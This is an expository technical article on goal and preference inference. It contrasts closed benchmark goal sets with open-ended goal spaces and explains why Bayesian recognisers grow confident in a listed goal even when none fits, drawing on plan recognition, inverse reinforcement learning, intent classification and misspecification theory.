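# Closed Goal Sets and Open-Ended Goal Spaces in Evaluations of Goal and Preference Inference

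## What it means to infer a goal from a fixed list

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do or say. Most systems for this task choose from a goal set, which is a collection of candidate goals, reward functions or labels that a designer fixed beforehand. For example, a kitchen robot might store 30 recipes and watch a cook lay out ingredients so that it can hand over the next ingredient. The robot has to work out which of the 30 dishes the cook is making. If the cook is making a different dish, every stored recipe is wrong, and the useful response would be to stop guessing.

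Suppose the robot's developers test it with cooks who make only the 30 stored dishes. The score then measures only how well the robot tells those dishes apart. The goal set in such a test is *closed*, meaning that the developers know it in advance and the true goal is guaranteed to be in it. A real kitchen is closer to an *open-ended goal space*, a range of possible goals that nobody can fully list in advance, so any list may omit the true one. A true goal that is missing from the system's goal set is an *out-of-set goal*.

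Sochacki and colleagues (2023) tested a small version of this robot in *Recognition of Human Chef's Intentions for Incremental Learning of Cookbook*. They gave it a set of salad recipes and had it watch videos of a person making salads. The program turns each video and each recipe into a vector, computes how similar they are, and adds a new recipe only if the video differs substantially from everything in the cookbook. It picked the right recipe in 93% of demonstrations. According to the University of Cambridge's *Robot ‘chef’ learns to recreate recipes from watching food videos*, the cookbook held eight salads, the robot watched 16 videos, and it correctly recognised a ninth salad as new. This is a tiny test of novelty, but it checks both whether the robot can pick the right recipe and whether it can tell that no recipe fits, while most evaluations of goal inference check only whether the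 system picks the right goal.

### Three fields that share the task

Plan recognition is the inference of an agent's goal or plan from its observed actions. Researchers usually call it goal recognition when they infer only the goal. The input is a model of the environment (which actions exist, what each requires and what it changes), a sequence of observed actions, often with gaps, and a list of candidate goals. The output is a ranking of the candidates or a probability for each. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, describe this as planning in reverse, because the recogniser starts from part of a plan and looks for the goal. Their lists are short, averaging from 2 candidates in a campus domain to 20 in a word-spelling domain, with 3 in a kitchen domain. Researchers still use this format, and *Removing Planner Bias in Goal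 Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) adopts the formulation that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2009.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward or cost function that a person's behaviour tends to optimise. The classic input is a demonstration, such as a person guiding a robot arm through a task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that many other kinds of behaviour can be used in the same way, including comparisons between two trajectories, physical corrections, and switching the robot off. The goal set is a family of reward functions. In the paper's running example, a robot crosses a room with a rug in it, and each candidate reward has three weights, for avoiding the rug, not getting dirty and reaching the destination. The output is a single reward function or a probability distribution over the family.

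Intent classification assigns a user's utterance one label from a fixed list of request types, such as "transfer money" or "send a text", usually with a confidence score. This list is the goal set. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset with 150 labels in 10 domains, now known as CLINC150. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (2026) uses CLINC150 and two other common datasets, Banking77, which has 77 labels, and StackOverflow, which has 20. In this field, a goal outside the set is called an out-of-scope request. Larson and colleagues give the example "How are my sports teams doing", an ordinary question for an assistant that fits none of the 150 labels.

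Researchers in all three areas have noticed that work in their field tends to start from a fixed list of possible answers. Larson and colleagues complained that the label sets in existing text classification data covered every example. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) raises the problem for robots that learn objectives from people, and uses the term *misspecification* for cases where none of the hypotheses available to the model is true. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) observes that computational models of human goal inference mostly start from a small, fixed set of goals and don't explain how people come up with candidate goals.

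### From behaviour to probabilities

Much of plan recognition and IRL also shares its mathematics. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after some behaviour is proportional to the product of its prior (how probable the goal was beforehand) and its likelihood (how probable the behaviour would be if that goal were the true one). For a goal set $G$ and an observed action $a$:

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g' \in G} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

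The left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator adds up prior times likelihood for every goal in the set, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. Ramírez and Geffner apply the rule to lists of goals, while Bobu and colleagues apply it to cost functions, with an integral in place of the sum because their hypotheses form a continuum.

The likelihood requires some model of how people act. The strictest option is to assume perfect rationality. Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 method did this and discarded every goal for which the observed actions were not part of an optimal plan, so that one detour could eliminate the whole list, true goal included. The usual replacement is the noisily rational (or "Boltzmann-rational") choice model, in which the probability of an action falls exponentially with its cost:

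$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_g(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, C_g(a')}}$$

Here $C_g(a)$ is the cost of reaching goal $g$ through action $a$, and the sum runs over every action the person could have taken. In papers that use rewards instead of costs, the same formula has a plus sign. The rationality parameter $\beta$ controls how likely the best action is under the model. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the best action becomes nearly certain. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes the model as widely used in both inverse planning and IRL, and as able to account for non-systematic departures from the best action.

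In an invented example, the robot has only two recipes, omelette and pancakes, which are equally likely beforehand. For pancakes, fetching the flour now leads to a total of 10 steps and putting it off leads to 12. For an omelette, fetching the flour is a detour that raises the total from 6 steps to 8. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihood of fetching flour is $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$ under pancakes and $1/(1+e^{2}) \approx 0.12$ under omelette. Once the cook fetches the flour, the posterior for pancakes is 0.88. It would be 0.98 with $\beta = 2$, 0.73 with $\beta = 0.5$, and still 0.5 with $\beta = 0$. Ramírez and Geffner compute their likelihoods this way. For each goal, a planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations and the lowest-cost plan that does not, and the difference in cost times $\beta$ determines the odds.

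If the cook is actually making dumplings, the calculation still gives pancakes a probability of 0.88, because the denominator includes only omelette and pancakes.

The size of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the costs. Bobu and colleagues point out that multiplying the cost weights by a constant and dividing $\beta$ by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged. A $\beta$ of 2 in one paper therefore can't be compared with a $\beta$ of 2 in another unless both measure cost in the same way.

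### What "open" can mean

The word "open" blurs the differences among three situations: a short list that contains the true goal, a very long list that contains it, and a space that may not contain it. The game Block Words illustrates the first two. An observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to infer the word. Earlier versions supplied a fixed set of 5 to 20 possible words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) removed the list and told participants that the goal might be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell.

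They call this open-ended, and for a human player it is, since the player has to think of the right word before weighing it. But the 9 to 11 blocks in each scenario could spell only 145 to 807 dictionary words, and the true word was always among them. The goal set was therefore large but closed, and the researchers ran an exact Bayesian model over all of it for comparison. The game was hard because it required searching that set. A system that fails at it has missed a word it could in principle have found by going through the dictionary.

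Searching a fixed list cannot find a goal that is not on it. If the cook is making a dish that is not among the robot's 30 recipes, the robot will not identify it, however carefully it compares the cook's actions with each recipe.

The size of a goal set is a poor guide to which of these situations a system is in, and IRL has the clearest example. Bobu and colleagues describe a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table, with a cost function that is a weighted sum of three features of the trajectory $x$:

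$$C_\theta(x) = \theta_1\,\Phi_{\text{efficiency}}(x) + \theta_2\,\Phi_{\text{table}}(x) + \theta_3\,\Phi_{\text{laptop}}(x)$$

The features measure how fast the arm moves, how far the cup is from the table and how close it comes to a laptop. The weights vary continuously, so there are infinitely many candidate objectives. The set is still closed if the test draws its simulated people from weightings of these three features, because the true objective is then guaranteed to be among the hypotheses. If a person cares about a fourth feature, such as the cup's distance from their own body, no choice of $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ expresses it. At best, some weighting produces similar behavior by accident, for instance because the person is sitting behind the laptop. An infinite set can therefore omit the goal that matters, even though a dictionary of 807 words contains it. Bobu and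 colleagues argue that richer models don't remove this problem, because any model could fail to capture the motivation behind some human action.

### Noise, changes of goal and combinations

Behaviour that looks odd under every listed goal can have causes other than an out-of-set goal. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the place she was always going. She may have changed her mind. Or she may have finished an errand the observer didn't know about, such as posting a letter. The designer of an evaluation has to know which of these cases it contains, because a system can handle one and fail at another.

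Noisy pursuit of a listed goal is the mildest case. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate it with an agent on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations, A to F. The agent reaches E, but its path fits no shortest route to any of the six, so their earlier method would have ruled out every candidate, including the true goal. The version with $\beta$ ranks A, B and C highest up to step 3, C and D after step 7, and only E after step 11.

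An agent can pursue a goal badly through poor planning as well as random slips. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, study agents that collect gems behind locked doors. One has to backtrack for a key it should have picked up earlier. Another uses its first key too soon and never reaches the gem. Adding randomness to each action describes these planning errors badly, so the researchers model an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. The gem is still one of the listed goals. Sensor errors are different, because the agent acts sensibly but the record of its actions is wrong. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) excludes such corrupted observations from its definition of the task.

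A change of goal is different because no single goal explains the whole sequence, even though each part has a listed explanation. Baker and colleagues tested how people deal with this. Sixteen participants watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The researchers then compared several models with the ratings:

| What the model allows | Correlation with people's ratings | Best-fitting β |
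|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A goal that can change along the way | 0.97 | 2.0 |
| A final goal with at most one subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 2.5 |

The fixed-goal model has a low value in the $\beta$ column because it could explain a detour only as noise, and so fitted best with a very noisy agent. The models with richer goals needed much less noise to account for the same ratings of the same movements. Noise in these models is whatever the available goals leave unexplained, so a low fitted $\beta$ may reflect a poor goal set as much as a careless person. The subgoal model represented the unknown errand as a stop at some location in the maze. Because the maze has a finite number of squares, this turned a goal unknown to the observer into one that the model could enumerate.

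Combinations of listed goals are harder to classify. A cook who makes soup and bread at the same time is pursuing two listed goals, but a recogniser that must return only one cannot answer correctly. *GRAML* (2025) notes that the usual definition in goal recognition assumes the actor pursues only one goal. Under that definition the pair is formally an out-of-set goal, although both halves are on the list. The cup-moving robot can represent an equivalent combination, because a weighting can favour the table and avoid the laptop at once. The same wish can therefore be inside one system's goal set and outside another's, and it makes sense to count combinations separately from goals no part of which is in the system's set.

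Bobu and colleagues use three demonstrations of the cup task to show how an out-of-set goal differs from noise. Their robot estimates $\beta$ together with the weights. For a computer-generated, perfectly efficient demonstration of "keep the cup near the table", the robot assigned a high probability to the correct weights at the highest available $\beta$. For a real person's imperfect demonstration of the same objective, it still favoured the correct weights, but with less certainty and at a moderately high $\beta$. The third demonstration was also computer-generated and perfect, but its objective, keeping the cup away from the person's body, was outside the robot's set. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the weightings and was concentrated at the lowest values of $\beta$, which meant that the model classed this demonstration as the most random of the three even though it contained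 no randomness.

The contrast is that sharp partly because the hypothesis space is small. Bobu and colleagues warn that when a person wants something outside the space, a hypothesis within it may still explain the current input fairly well, so the robot treats the misspecification as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the space becomes more expressive. The only solution they see is to get much more input from the person, because even if some hypothesis fits each piece, eventually no single hypothesis will fit them all.

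## How to find the goal-set assumption in a benchmark

Some people in a test must want something outside the robot's goal set for the test to reveal whether the robot mistakes such goals for noise. In most benchmarks nobody does, and papers rarely point this out. Readers can usually tell from the task's formal definition, the description of how the researchers made the test problems, and the scoring rule. Plan recognition is a good field to practise on because its papers define the task precisely and its benchmarks are public.

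### The formal definition

Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, define a plan recognition problem as a triple:

$$T = \langle P, \mathcal{G}, O \rangle$$

Here $P$ is the model of the environment, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of possible goals, and $O$ is the sequence of observed actions. The solution is every goal in $\mathcal{G}$ that has at least one lowest-cost plan containing the observed actions in that order. In the first example, an agent starts in room A and could be heading for room C, I or K. An observer sees it go from A to B and later from F to G. Those moves fit a shortest route to I and a shortest route to K, but no shortest route to C, so the solution is I and K.

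This definition doesn't mention a true goal or require $\mathcal{G}$ to contain it. The 2010 version comes closer. Ramírez and Geffner add a prior probability for each goal in the set, and because the priors sum to one, they leave no probability for anything outside it. Later papers state the guarantee explicitly. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) defines $\mathcal{G}$ as a set that includes the correct hidden goal $G^*$, and *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) uses almost the same wording. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (May 2026) also includes the condition $G^* \in \mathcal{G}$. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) is the most explicit, and says that its wording "bakes into the definition" the assumption that some listed goal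 explains the observations.

A reader can also check which answers the definition allows. Pereira and colleagues require a nonempty subset of the candidates, which rules out "none of these". The 2009 method could rule out every candidate and return an empty set. If a test guarantees that the true goal is among the candidates, an empty set is always a mistake, so forbidding it does no harm. But an empty set would have been the right answer for the cook making dumplings, whose goal was not among the candidates.

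### Where the test problems come from

In the 2009 experiments, Ramírez and Geffner took an environment and a goal set, picked one member of the set as the hidden goal, and had a planner find an optimal plan for it. They then sampled 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the plan's actions, three times each, and also kept the full plan. The planner can't produce any actions without a goal, and that goal comes from the same set that the recogniser later receives.

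The exact version of their method therefore includes the right answer 100% of the time by construction. The observations come from an optimal plan for the hidden goal, so that goal always has an optimal plan that fits them, and the method cannot discard it. Only the number of other goals it keeps varies. In the word-spelling domain, where the lists held 20.3 words on average, 10.3 words remained after 10% of the actions, 3.7 after 30% and 1.2 after the full plan.

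Later benchmarks kept the procedure. Pereira and colleagues extended the collection to 15 domains, six of them from Ramírez and Geffner's work, and used off-the-shelf planners to generate larger problems. Anyone can inspect the result. In the public *Goal and Plan Recognition Dataset*, each problem has a file called hyps.dat, which lists the candidate goals, and a file called real_hyp.dat, which holds the true goal. The documentation describes the true goal as a member of the candidate set, and a short script can confirm this for every problem. (Deleting the true goal from hyps.dat is also the simplest way to break the guarantee.)

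Meneguzzi and colleagues built a variant with 8,288 problems by choosing the true goal first and then adding at least five randomly generated candidates, so each list always includes the true goal. Random candidates might also be easy to tell apart from the true goal, although in the Blocks World part of this benchmark an average of 8.3 out of 20 candidates still fitted the evidence when the recogniser saw 10% of an optimal plan. The University of Rochester's *Monroe Plan Corpus*, a set of 5,000 artificial disaster-management sessions, also starts from the goal. A program picks a goal at random from the domain's plan library, which has 10 types of goal, and a planner generates the actions.

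A list of candidate goals can make recognition much easier, as a small example from Pereira and colleagues shows. An agent has six lettered blocks and may be building RED, BED or SAD, read from the top of the tower down. Its plan for RED ends with placing E on D, picking up R and placing R on E. Only RED contains an R, so an observer who has the list and expects sensible behaviour can identify the goal once the agent picks up R. Without the list, even the finished tower is ambiguous, because the agent could go on to place B on top and spell BRED. A recogniser can score well on these three words without having to rule out BRED, because the designers had already excluded it.

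### What counts as a correct answer

The usual scoring rule in goal recognition goes back to the 2010 paper by Ramírez and Geffner. A recogniser returns all the goals that tie for most likely, and the answer counts as correct if the hidden goal is among them. Ramírez and Geffner reported the share of correct answers and the average number of goals returned, which later papers call accuracy and spread. Accuracy alone is easy to inflate. A recogniser that always returns the whole list of candidate goals scores 100%, but only because the list always contains the hidden goal.

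*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* uses this rule and reports enough detail to calculate its effect. The researchers gave four language models a description of the environment, the candidate goals and the observed actions, with no examples or task-specific training. They told the models that one of the listed goals was correct, and asked them to score each goal, with scores summing to one, and then list the goals tied for the highest score. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 (its frontier model at the time of the experiments) and open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B. For comparison, the researchers ran the landmark-based method from Pereira and colleagues. A landmark is a step that every plan for a goal must include, and the method picks the goals with the largest share of their landmarks already observed.

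The problems came from four of the 15 domains. Campus (recognising a student's activity from movements) has 2 candidates per problem, while Driverlog (deliveries by truck) averages 7.1, Dock-Worker Robots (moving containers) 7.3, and Blocks World 20.3. The recogniser received 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the agent's actions. The researchers ran each experiment once and reported no error bars. This matters most for Campus, which has only 15 problems at each observation level, so one problem shifts the result by 6.7 percentage points.

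On Campus with 10% of the actions, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 100% while returning an average of 1.9 of the 2 candidate goals. The paper also reports precision, which gives each answer 1 divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer therefore earns 1 point if it names one goal and half a point if it names both. GPT-4o's precision was 53.3%, or 8 points over 15 problems. Since all 15 answers were correct, it must have named both goals 14 times and one goal once. The landmark method had a lower accuracy of 86.7%, but by the same arithmetic it named only the right goal in 11 of the 15 problems.

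For longer lists it helps to compare a recogniser with random choice. A random set of $k$ goals out of $n$ contains the true one with probability $k/n$. On Blocks World at 10%, GPT-OSS scored 63.1% and returned 6.6 of 20.3 goals on average. A random set of that size would contain the true goal about 33% of the time, so GPT-OSS did about twice as well as chance. These are the figures for all five recognisers in that setting:

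| Recogniser | Goals returned (of 20.3) | Accuracy | Accuracy of a random set that size | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark-based | 1.3 | 44.3% | 6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 6.6 | 63.1% | 33% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4 | 53.3% | 32% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 43.5% | 26% | 14.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% |

Precision has the advantage that its chance level doesn't depend on how many goals a recogniser returns. A random set of $k$ goals scores $1/k$ with probability $k/n$, so its expected precision is $1/n$ for any $k$. That is 4.9% on Blocks World and 50% on Campus, which puts GPT-4o's 53.3% on Campus barely above chance. Accuracy and precision also rank the recognisers differently, with GPT-OSS 19 points ahead of the landmark method on accuracy but 18 points behind it on precision. A kitchen robot that can hand over only one ingredient should be judged on precision, while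 a system that can prepare for several possibilities at once can use a larger set of goals.

Accuracy over all four domains changed as follows with the share of actions observed:

| Recogniser | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark-based | 44.8% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 85.6% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 78.5% |
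| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 21.2% | 24.5% |

The landmark method and GPT-OSS improved steadily. Qwen 3.5 often produced no usable answer, so its row mostly measures whether it could follow the output format. Part of GPT-5.4's score at 10% came from returning long lists. Its score fell between 10 and 30% as it went from returning 4.6 goals to 2.0, but its precision rose from 14.9 to 22.4%.

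The paper interprets GPT-4o's lack of improvement as a failure to integrate evidence, which is probably too harsh for Blocks World. GPT-4o's accuracy there was 43.5% with 10% of the plan and 41.3% with the full plan, but it used the extra actions to narrow its answers from 5.3 goals to 2.0, which lowered the chance level from 26% to 10%. The interpretation fits Dock-Worker Robots much better. With the full plan, GPT-4o was right 25% of the time while returning 1.9 of 7.3 goals, and a random set of that size would do just as well.

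The scoring rule can also treat answers that amount to "can't tell" inconsistently. In one Blocks World problem, GPT-OSS gave all 21 candidates the same score. Its explanation was that the observed actions broke the rules of the domain, so the goal could not be determined. (They appeared to break the rules because some actions were missing from the record, a possibility the prompt did not mention.) Because all 21 goals tied for first place, the rule counts this answer as correct. In another problem, Qwen 3.5 also flagged a broken rule, but its output called the sequence impossible and named no goal, which receives no credit. If an agent were pursuing an unlisted goal, a uniform score would be the closest thing to "none of these" that this format allows, but a reader could not distinguish it from "any of these".

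### Questions for an audit

The same five questions work for a benchmark in any of the three fields.

1. Who wrote the list? If the people who chose the true goals also wrote the candidates, the list contains information that a deployed system would lack. The author's choices also decide which goals count as out-of-set. In a 2010 test about computer intrusion, Ramírez and Geffner listed combinations of up to three attacks on three servers as goals in their own right. A hacker who both steals data and vandalises a server is therefore inside that goal set, and would have been outside a list of single attacks.

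2. Does it always contain the answer? If the definition doesn't settle this, the procedure for generating problems usually does, and so do the data files. In IRL, the equivalent check is whether the simulated demonstrators take their rewards from the learner's own family of rewards. In intent classification, it is whether every test utterance has one of the system's labels.

3. How many candidates are there, and how similar are they? The number gives the chance level. Similarity is harder to judge, but it helps to know how many candidates still fit the evidence. With 10% of the actions, Ramírez and Geffner found that about half the words in their spelling domain still fitted, compared with 2.0 of 11.3 destinations in a navigation domain. Their 20-word dictionaries used only eight different letters, which made the words hard to tell apart. It is also worth looking for candidates that are steps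 on the way to other candidates. Pereira and colleagues point out that an agent that passes through one goal to reach another has fully achieved both, and they exclude such pairs from their proofs. Averages over several domains can hide all this. In the language-model study, Blocks World supplies 246 of the 429 problems at every level below 100%, so the overall figures mostly reflect its long lists.

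4. May the system abstain? Look at the output format, at the instructions, and at what happens to an empty answer or one that isn't on the list. A requirement that scores sum to one already excludes abstention. In one case in the language-model study, Qwen 3.5 named a goal that was not among the candidates. The answer was plainly confused, but the format would have given a sensible unlisted goal no credit either.

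5. What counts as correct? An accuracy figure needs the spread beside it, and it is worth checking the formula. Pereira and colleagues describe accuracy as the share of problems in which the true goal is among those returned, but the formula they print adds true positives and true negatives and divides by the total. Applied to each candidate separately, that formula would give 90% to a recogniser that returned one wrong goal out of 20, because it correctly left out 18 others.

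Even a perfect reasoner can lose points under the containment rule. Ramírez and Geffner note that the hidden goal is sometimes not the most likely one given the observations, because another goal predicts them better. In their grid domain, with 10% of the actions observed, the recogniser that used an optimal planner included the hidden goal only 75% of the time.

The agreement ratio, which Meneguzzi and colleagues use as their main measure, avoids this problem and also penalises long answers. It compares the returned goals with a reference set of all the listed goals that fit the evidence about as well as the true one does. The ratio is the number of goals in both sets divided by the number in either. If two of 20 candidates belong in the reference set, returning all 20 gives a score of 0.1, returning only one of the two gives 0.5, and returning exactly those two gives 1. This is a fairer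 test of reasoning from partial evidence. But the reference set comes from the same list of candidates, so the agreement ratio doesn't test what happens when the true goal is missing from that list.

### The case for closed sets

Closed goal sets can still be a reasonable choice. The best argument for them is that they isolate the ability to tell goals apart using evidence. When the true goal is always available, a missing candidate or unusual wording of the goal can't cause a wrong answer. That leaves fewer explanations to check, and researchers can vary one factor at a time. For example, the language-model study reports that the models tended to neglect candidates in the middle of the list and that GPT-4o favoured the first one. Testing this properly only requires reordering the same candidates. The study describes goal recognition as an "unusually clean benchmark", with unambiguous answers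 and evidence that arrives step by step, and that seems right for the question it addresses.

Closed sets are also easy to reproduce and score. A program can compare the returned goals with the true one, so nobody has to judge whether "make lunch" and "prepare a sandwich" are the same goal. Because the files are public and the scoring rule has stayed the same since 2010, the researchers could test language models against an older planning method on identical problems. The two commercial models cost one or two US cents per problem.

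The last argument is that some products have a finite menu. It holds when the goal itself has to come from the menu, as it does for a warehouse robot that gets every job from a dispatch system. If another robot has to infer which job the warehouse robot is doing, a closed test with a realistic mix of jobs is a fair simulation of the real task. The argument is weaker when the menu limits only what the system can do. The lift in one of the standard planning domains can only take passengers to its floors, but people can want things from a system that it can't do, as with Larson and colleagues' question about sports teams. A closed test is therefore not a fair simulation for a kitchen robot or a voice assistant, because the benchmark doesn't measure how often people want something that isn't on the list.

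## Why inference over a fixed list settles on a goal when none fits

A recogniser that uses Bayes' rule often assigns a higher probability to one of its listed goals with every action it observes, even when the person wants something that isn't on the list. This happens because the denominator in Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals sum to one, however badly they all fit.

### Relative and absolute fit

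In an invented example, a recogniser's list contains three goals, A, B and C, which are equally likely beforehand. The person is pursuing a fourth goal, D. Five actions are available at each step, so someone choosing at random would take each with probability 0.2. Each action the person takes has a probability of 0.02 under A, 0.01 under B and 0.005 under C.

All three goals therefore predict the behaviour worse than random choice does. In the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.02 means that the action leaves someone pursuing A about 2.5 steps worse off than the alternatives would, if the other four actions are equally good. The same calculation gives 3.2 steps for B and 3.9 for C, so A is only the goal for which the person's moves look least wasteful.

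After $n$ actions, the posterior for A is:

$$P(A \mid n) = \frac{0.02^n}{0.02^n + 0.01^n + 0.005^n} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-n} + 4^{-n}}$$

The original probabilities no longer appear on the right-hand side, which depends only on A fitting twice as well as B and four times as well as C. The table also gives the posterior's entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Entropy is highest when all goals are equally likely (1.58 bits for three goals) and zero when one is certain.

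| Actions observed | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) | How many times better random choice fits than A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 1.38 | 10 |
| 2 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 0.96 | 100 |
| 5 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | <0.1% | 0.01 | 10 billion |

The recogniser can't use the last column, because random choice is not one of its hypotheses. (A catch-all hypothesis would put it there.)

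Suppose a second person really is pursuing A, and each of their actions has a probability of 0.8 under A, 0.4 under B and 0.2 under C. The ratios are the same as before, so the posterior is the same at every step. Multiplying all the likelihoods by the same number doesn't change it. The 97% is the probability of A given that the goal is A, B or C. Only the second person's goal is one of these, but the posterior is the same for both people, so it can't be used to tell whether a person's goal is on the list.

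*Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* (2016) gives a statistical example of a model that is strongly favored over its alternative but still fits the data poorly. The paper calculates the usual relative probabilities and also an absolute measure of how closely each model approximates the data, using a flexible reference model. In one simulated case, the fuller of two models had a relative probability of 1, but the absolute measures for both were close to zero.

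### Berk's theorem

The statistician Robert Berk worked out where the posterior ends up when every hypothesis is wrong. As Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed, it concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth as observations accumulate. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a goal $g$ it is:

$$D(p^* \,\|\, p_g) = \sum_a p^*(a) \log \frac{p^*(a)}{p_g(a)}$$

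Here $p^*(a)$ is the true probability of action $a$, and $p_g(a)$ is its probability under goal $g$. The divergence is zero if they are identical for every action and grows as $p_g$ fits the person's behaviour less well. If someone pursuing D is certain to take the observed action at each step, the divergence is $\log(1/0.02) \approx 3.9$ for A, 4.6 for B and 5.3 for C. It would be 1.6 for random choice.

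Fudenberg (2024), in *Consistency of Bayesian Learning*, proves the theorem for a finite list of hypotheses. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the observer does not influence them, that every hypothesis has a nonzero prior probability, and that no hypothesis rules out anything that can happen. It compares the hypothesis closest to that distribution with a worse one. Each observation adds a term to the logarithm of the ratio of the worse hypothesis's likelihood to the closest one's, and these terms are negative on average. By the law of large numbers, their sum goes to minus infinity, so the probability of the worse hypothesis goes to zero.

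For infinite sets, such as the continuous reward weights in IRL, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) requires a finite minimum divergence, enough prior probability near the closest hypothesis, and a limit on the complexity of the set. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which prior probability near the minimum divergence is not enough by itself.

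Independence is the least realistic condition for goal inference, since the steps a person can take next depend on where they are. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, extend the result to processes in which each outcome depends on the previous one. They also write the log-likelihood in a form that explains why more data makes the error more confident. If $f_t(a)$ is the share of the first $t$ observations in which action $a$ occurred, then:

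$$\log P(\text{data} \mid g) = -t\,D(f_t \,\|\, p_g) + t \sum_a f_t(a) \log f_t(a)$$

The last term is the same for every goal, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. With equal priors, the odds of A against B are $e$ to the power of $t$ times the difference in their divergences. That difference is 0.69 in the example, so the odds double with each action. They would also double if the two probabilities were 0.0002 and 0.0001. As data accumulates, the probability of the clearly worse goals on the list falls exponentially, however poorly the best one fits.

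#### Ties and near-ties

Berk noted that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not settle on one of them. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) later gave conditions under which it does converge to a single point. In Fudenberg's example, a coin is fair, but the observer considers only coins that land heads with probability 3/4, 1/4 or 1/10. The observer eventually rules out the 1/10 coin, then swings forever between near-certainty in the 3/4 coin and near-certainty in the 1/4 coin.

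Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove a related result for two equally wrong models. In a large sample, one model gets a posterior probability near 1, rather than each getting about one half, and which one depends on chance. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, illustrates this with a fair coin and two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.45 or 0.55. Getting 516 heads in 1,000 flips is unremarkable for a fair coin, yet it gives the 0.55 hypothesis a probability of 99.8%. Getting 484 heads would give the 0.45 hypothesis the same probability.

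Exact ties are probably rare in practice, but Huggins and Miller point out that near-ties behave the same way until there is enough data to separate the models. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) found an example in an influential macroeconomic study, which had compared nine versions of a model of the economy and given one a posterior probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35% of the resamples, one version exceeded 99%, but which version did so varied among five of the nine. A goal recogniser with the same problem could observe two people who share an unlisted goal and confidently assign them different listed ones.

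### M-closed and M-open

Statisticians classify problems by whether the true model is on the list of candidates. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) defines three cases, drawing partly on a 1994 book by Bernardo and Smith. A problem is *M-closed* if one of the listed models is true, although nobody knows which. It is *M-open* if the researchers know that the true model is not on the list and can't write it down, for instance because they lack the time or expertise. In the intermediate case, *M-complete*, the true model is not on the list, but the researchers can conceive of it and use the listed models for convenience. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that the boundary between M-complete and M-open is not entirely agreed upon.

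A benchmark with a closed goal set is M-closed, while a robot in a real kitchen usually faces an M-open problem. A test in which the designer deletes the true goal from the list is closest to M-complete, because the designer can still write down the missing goal. This makes the test easy to score but limits it to omissions somebody has thought of.

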